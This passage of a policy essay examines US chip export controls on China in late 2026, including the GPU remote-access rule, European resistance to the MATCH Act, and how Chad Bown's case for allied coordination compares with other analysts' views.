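The Trump administration, which had used chip sales as leverage with Beijing in 2025, was also tightening its own rules. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, issued a rule in mid-November to stop them from avoiding the restrictions this way.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that since 19 November, anyone supplying advanced chips anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is small by the standards of modern AI. Data centres that already serve such customers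 have 90 days to get a licence.

The bureau also began requiring licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it saw a risk of diversion to China. It exempted qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. There may be a good security reason for trusting American companies more, but a Malaysian data centre operator may suspect that the exemption is meant to favour its American competitors. CoCom's members had a similar suspicion about the lists that Washington drafted.

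The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Biden administration's plan for licensing advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and allies. The reversal supports Bown's claim that extraterritorial controls are hard to sustain, though American chip companies also opposed the rule, and a new administration had its own reasons to drop a predecessor's policy. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips still applies worldwide.

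### The allies in December 2026

European governments now oppose the MATCH Act more openly than they opposed any of the earlier chip controls. Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, calls this a sharp turn in a relationship that had "mostly bent to US pressure". The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "way too far". The next day, ten Dutch lawmakers submitted a motion asking the government to seek the European Commission's public rejection of the bill, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed" (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026).

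Bown predicted this reaction, in which elected politicians object in the name of national interest and sovereignty. But it came almost four years after his essay, and after the Dutch had tightened their own controls several times. Some of it may also be meant for a Chinese audience. The Dutch foreign minister was in Beijing on 25 November when he told reporters that his government was working to stop the bill. He and his Chinese counterpart then issued a joint declaration on the importance of consulting each other about export controls.

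The MATCH Act would cost ASML a large but not ruinous amount of revenue. JPMorgan estimates that it would cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. Even without the bill, ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall to about 20% in 2026. The Japanese companies Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon face the same pressure.

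The allies haven't abandoned the controls they already have. Šefčovič says the EU shares the aim of keeping dangerous technology from being misused, and that there is "no leakage" from Europe. The dispute is about how many older machines to include, whether to stop servicing those already in China, and above all who decides. Sjoerdsma says that if the bill passes, he will ask the American administration not to enforce it. This is a much milder response than in 1982, when European governments told their companies to ignore the American pipeline embargo. France's trade minister has gone a little further than Sjoerdsma, saying that all the EU's instruments "remain available".

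Congress may pass the bill within weeks as part of the annual defence bill. According to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), a vote is expected in mid-December, and the bill has almost no chance of defeat as long as it stays attached to the defence bill. Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026) reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, has called the bill "extremely unwise" and plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. This may achieve little, because the White House has reportedly told the Europeans that Congress is responsible for the bill.

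## What Bown asks of the allies, and how others have answered

Bown hoped to prevent disputes like the one over the MATCH Act. He ends his essay by listing what joint controls would require of Washington. It must persuade its allies that doing nothing would be worse than losing sales, share intelligence with them, stop its other economic policies from undercutting the controls, and win over Congress. Bown gives each condition only a few sentences, and some are much harder to meet than he suggests.

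### Bown's conditions

Bown wants allies to weigh their economic losses against the "joint costs of inaction". But a Dutch minister will compare Dutch losses with Dutch benefits. Even if a control would leave the allies better off as a group, each might do best if the others stopped selling while its own firms carried on. The temptation depends on the product. The Dutch can't free-ride on a ban on EUV machines, because there can be no ban without Dutch participation. They could more easily free-ride on a ban on deposition machines, which American and Japanese firms also make.

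Economists usually propose that those who gain most from a control compensate those who lose most. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno judge that the United States has more at stake than its allies in the security competition with China, while Europe and East Asia have more at stake in trade. On that view, the United States should expect to compensate its allies.

Bown thought demand for machines from subsidised chip plants could partly compensate American, Dutch and Japanese equipment makers for what they lost in China. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $52 billion for the American chip industry, including $39 billion for manufacturing, and added a 25% tax credit for spending on plants and equipment. Japan and Europe were also subsidising plants.

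The American chip industry had made a similar connection years earlier. *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang 2024) traces the rough size of the industry's request for government money to a study the industry commissioned in 2020. That study estimated that the government would have to replace $49 billion in lost revenue from Chinese device makers.

The offsetting subsidies came slowly. The Commerce Department announced its first CHIPS Act award, $35 million for a defence contractor, in December 2023, fourteen months after the controls, though several chipmakers had already started building in the expectation of money. Recipients also could not use the subsidies to benefit China, an awkward condition for allied firms such as TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, which all had multi-billion-dollar plants there.

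Bown has since found another flaw. In EconoFact's *How to Win a Trade War* (2026), an interview about his new book of that name, he said the tax credits had gotten plants built but the policy had neglected demand for their chips. Intel and Samsung can now make leading-edge chips in the United States, yet Nvidia and AMD still use TSMC. This also affects the equipment makers, because a plant without enough customers won't order many more machines.

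Bown's example of policies that work against each other comes from the first Trump administration. In 2019 and 2020, the Commerce Department was restricting sales of chips and equipment to China while Trump's trade representative was telling Beijing to buy more of both under the "Phase One" trade agreement. Bown attributes this to a failure to make sure the whole administration understood its priorities. He therefore wants intelligence about the threat to reach trade and finance ministers as well as security officials.

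The H20 affair of 2025 is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to stay within the 2023 limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the second Trump administration stopped the sales by requiring a licence, and in July it said it would grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, tied the reversal to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales, which looks very much like an export tax, which the US constitution forbids.

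If the chip was dangerous in April, the magnets and the money did not make it less dangerous. A Dutch minister who had given up some of ASML's sales on security grounds could reasonably wonder whether Washington took those grounds seriously. The question is still open. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a choice between a "transactional approach" to China and robust enforcement. The research firm expects the government to end up somewhere in between.

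Bown's condition about intelligence is the most original of the four. He expects the United States to supply most of the information, but he wants allies to stop American officials from "seeing threats that are not there". His 2020 paper described the problem that outsiders can't tell a real danger from an excuse for protectionism. This condition would help because allied governments that have seen the evidence can judge for themselves.

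A government can't necessarily share intelligence about a threat with its voters, whom Bown also expects it to convince. Such intelligence also doesn't show that a control reduces the threat. Wolf (2024), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, reports that the Commerce Department's export control bureau lacks the resources to evaluate most of its controls properly.

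Bown's last condition came from the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, a climate law whose tax rules discriminated against electric vehicles from allied countries. The allies feared a return to "America first". The Biden administration had set up a Trade and Technology Council with the European Union partly to avoid such disputes, but the council couldn't bind Congress. The administration later softened the rules by letting leased cars qualify for a tax credit wherever they were made, and Bown wrote a separate paper on how this solved South Korea's problem. The MATCH Act, which sets a fixed deadline for allies, would leave officials less room for such adjustments.

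### Do the allies need a new CoCom?

Bown's essay seems to have drawn little direct comment. Lind and Mastanduno cover much of the same history without citing the essay, and even Bown and Wang omit it from their reference list. Many people have worked on the same question, but their answers should not be read as replies to him.

Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security also warned that foreign firms would replace American suppliers if their governments did not adopt similar controls. Her article *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023) appeared in the online magazine War on the Rocks on 6 January, eighteen days before Bown's. She was more confident than Bown about the short term, when she thought China could not replace the American technology it had lost. Bown asks for harmonised controls in general, but Kilcrease suggested where negotiators could start.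 She advised seeking agreement first on the most important chokepoints and on the products that foreign firms could most easily replace.

In *Choking on Export Controls?*, Kilcrease (2025) calls the agreement with Japan and the Netherlands a political success, and a milestone because the three countries adopted joint controls against China in peacetime and outside any formal regime. She credits persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations, a clear security justification, and the goodwill the Biden administration had built by working with allies on Russia.

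This is the best evidence that Bown's kind of persuasion can work. Persuasion explains the 2023 agreement better than it explains the Dutch decision of September 2024, which followed an American threat. Kilcrease also calls the agreement a "single tactical victory". Japan and the Netherlands never matched all the American rules. In particular, they did not stop their citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip plants.

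Wolf offers a reason for such gaps that Bown misses. Most allies wrote their export control laws for the regimes of the 1990s, which dealt mainly with weapons of mass destruction and conventional arms. These laws let a government restrict goods on an agreed list, but often don't let it restrict an unlisted product based on who will use it, or stop its citizens from providing a service. Some of what Washington sees as reluctance may therefore be a lack of legal power, which threats can't fix.

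Wolf and Emily Weinstein called for a new regime in May 2022, five months before the chip rules. Wolf's version would leave out Russia and cover products that matter to Chinese and Russian power more broadly, along with tools for human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. Allies that joined would get lower trade barriers and better market access. Washington would appoint a senior official to work only on the regime, and would help allies write the laws they lack.

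Bown's main precedent is the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Neither Russia nor China belongs to it, and Wolf says it is the only existing regime to have made significant changes to its controls in recent years, for example by adding software for DNA synthesisers. The comparison is limited because ASML has a great deal to lose in China, while nobody loses a large export market by controlling nerve agents and marine toxins.

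Trade incentives would help somewhat, but they don't guarantee much. Wolf's regime would still depend on what each government did at home, and Geoffrey Gertz, a colleague of Kilcrease, warns that a binding promise in a trade deal to align with American security measures doesn't ensure that a government will carry it out.

Lind and Mastanduno agree with Bown and Wolf that effective controls need coordination, but they advise against a formal regime because it would force allies to choose sides. The experience of 2023 supports them, since the Dutch and the Japanese might have found it much harder to sign a treaty that named China than to make their unpublished agreement with Washington. Soumaya Keynes, Bown's co-author, made a similar point about Britain when she told EconoFact that "no one wants to choose," because the country wants cheap Chinese goods but depends on the United States for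 its nuclear deterrent.

This advice is compatible with Bown's, since he doesn't ask for a treaty or a new CoCom. But Lind and Mastanduno add that the list has to stay short, a point he leaves out. They describe the allied consensus as "narrow and fragile" and doubt that Washington can resist widening the controls. One reason is that civilian technology supports military power, so almost any advanced product can look strategic. A 1976 Pentagon report argued for controlling even commercial computers because using them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. Politicians also compete to look tough on the rival. These pressures can easily expand a list the allies accepted into one they would have refused.

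Wolf's legal reforms could be combined with Lind and Mastanduno's informality if each ally passed broader laws and used them quietly, without a treaty that named a target. *Export Controls the Keys to Forging a Transatlantic Tech Shield*, from CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, comes close to this. It recommends that Washington avoid coercing its allies and that Europe repair its fragmented system and settle on a policy towards China. Bown addresses almost all of his advice to Washington, but even if Washington met all his conditions, it would still need European governments that could agree among themselves.

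### Would joint controls be enough?

James Lewis, who helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, is much more sceptical. In *The End of Export Controls*, written in 2023 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, he argues that most controls on dual-use goods backfire because other countries develop replacements.

One of his cases is satellites. The United States blocked exports of satellites and their parts to China and put onerous conditions on European satellite makers who used American components. The Europeans built up their own suppliers, and American companies permanently lost part of the market. Bown's paragraph on extraterritorial controls needed an example like this. The mechanism was different, though, since European companies stopped buying American parts without needing a voter backlash to push them.

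Another of Lewis's cases is weaker. He says that after the Toshiba scandal the United States controlled its machine toolmakers so tightly that most went out of business. But the 1988 trade act loosened many controls that only the United States applied, and Japanese competitors were already beating American manufacturers.

Lewis makes an exception for chipmaking equipment. He believes the joint controls with Japan and the Netherlands "set China back years", while the American controls on chips only sped up China's efforts to make its own. He advises selling China chips but not the means of producing them. Trump administration officials gave a similar reason for allowing the H20 sales, saying they wanted Chinese developers to remain dependent on American technology.

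Lewis expects the replacements for American chips to come from China, and full agreement among the allies would not prevent that. Bown's distinction between unilateral and joint controls therefore doesn't capture this disagreement.

Smartphones provide some evidence for his view. Bown told EconoFact that a company called TechInsights takes phones apart to see what is in them. Huawei, which can't buy Western chips, uses mostly Chinese ones. Oppo and Vivo can still buy Western chips and mostly do, even though the Chinese government has pleaded with them to buy domestic ones. Huawei isn't a perfect comparison, because it was designing its own chips well before the controls. Still, Chinese companies seem to prefer Western chips as long as they can buy them.

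The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, takes the opposite view. FDD (2025) points out that China had been spending heavily on its chip industry since 2014, long before the controls. This means that the controls did not create China's ambition to make its own chips. But a chip industry needs customers as well as government money, and the controls gave Chinese chipmakers some customers who would rather have bought American chips.

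FDD's better argument is that controls "need not be perfect to be powerful". A delay raises China's costs and gives the United States and its allies time to extend their lead in AI. Lewis thought that restricting chips for this purpose reflected a misunderstanding of AI. He now looks wrong, because Chinese companies have rented advanced American chips in foreign data centres, which they would hardly do if domestic chips were good enough.

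Few of these writers deny that the controls have slowed China down, and they mostly disagree about what the delay is worth. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and that the government should combine narrow restrictions with sustained investment at home. He and two colleagues had earlier accepted, in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* (2025), that keeping the most advanced chip technology from China made sense for security.

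Another CSIS assessment, *Balancing the Ledger*, describes the main risk of relying on controls alone, which is that American firms lose market share and revenue as China invests in its own chips. Bown feared the same loss from backfilling, but an agreement among allies offers no protection when the sales go to Chinese firms. Wessner's remedy is closer to the CHIPS Act than to anything Bown asks of the allies.

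### Bown's later views

Bown repeated the essay's central premise in 2024, when he and Dan Wang, an expert on Chinese technology, wrote that American controls "would be ineffective if done unilaterally" because foreign companies would supply the goods instead. This explains why Washington wanted the Netherlands and Japan to join, but it doesn't explain why they agreed to.

The same article includes a case that is awkward for Bown's claim about compulsion. Bown and Wang write that the first American controls on Huawei failed because factories in Taiwan and South Korea, beyond the reach of American law, made the chips. The foreign direct product rule then cut Huawei off without any agreement among governments. Lind and Mastanduno point out that Huawei later "roared back" with its own technology. So the control weakened with time, as Bown would expect, but this was the work of Chinese engineers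 and had little to do with allied voters.

Bown and Wang also give China's response more attention than the 2023 essay did. They compare it with the aftermath of a 1986 agreement in which Japan, under American pressure, limited its chip exports. Prices steadied, and firms in Taiwan and South Korea were able to enter the market. The 2022 controls could similarly help Chinese chipmakers by sending them customers who used to buy from American firms. Chinese firms were also investing heavily in older kinds of chips, which the controls did not cover. Bown and Wang don't predict that China will succeed, and they say the controls have made catching up "undeniably more difficult".

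The 2023 essay was about Western technology in Chinese weapons, but by 2026 Bown was more worried about China's power to cut off goods that other countries can't do without, as it did with rare earths in 2025. In *How to Win a Trade War*, Keynes and Bown (2026) therefore treat export restrictions as something both sides use, and group them with import barriers in a part called "The Attack". They compare export controls to keeping an unruly teenager indoors, which they call "doable" but time-consuming. This is milder than the essay's "futile", though that word applied only to uncoordinated efforts.

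Bown still wants the United States to work with its allies. In *How to Win a Trade War*, an interview with the economist Paul Krugman, he said that dealing with American tariffs takes time that Europe, Canada, Japan and South Korea could spend on the harder task of reducing their dependence on China. He had made the same complaint about electric car subsidies in 2023.

Bown has become less hopeful that cooperation will come soon. Keynes doubts that the United States and its partners will manage it, and partly blames allies who have relied on the Americans to be tough. Bown told EconoFact that he wanted to be optimistic but that she was "probably right". If he still believes that controls can't work for long without the allies, he should expect American controls to have rather limited success for years.

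Bown and Keynes argued most over whether to ban Chinese cars that connect to the internet. This would be an import ban, but it raises the question of whether a threat is real, which Bown had wanted allies to help answer in 2023. Bown favoured a ban because someone in China might be able to stop the cars remotely and block a city's streets. Keynes objected that security officials tended to call such things "very scary" without sharing much evidence, and that other countries had not banned the cars. After the book was finished, further conversations convinced her that this risk was real.
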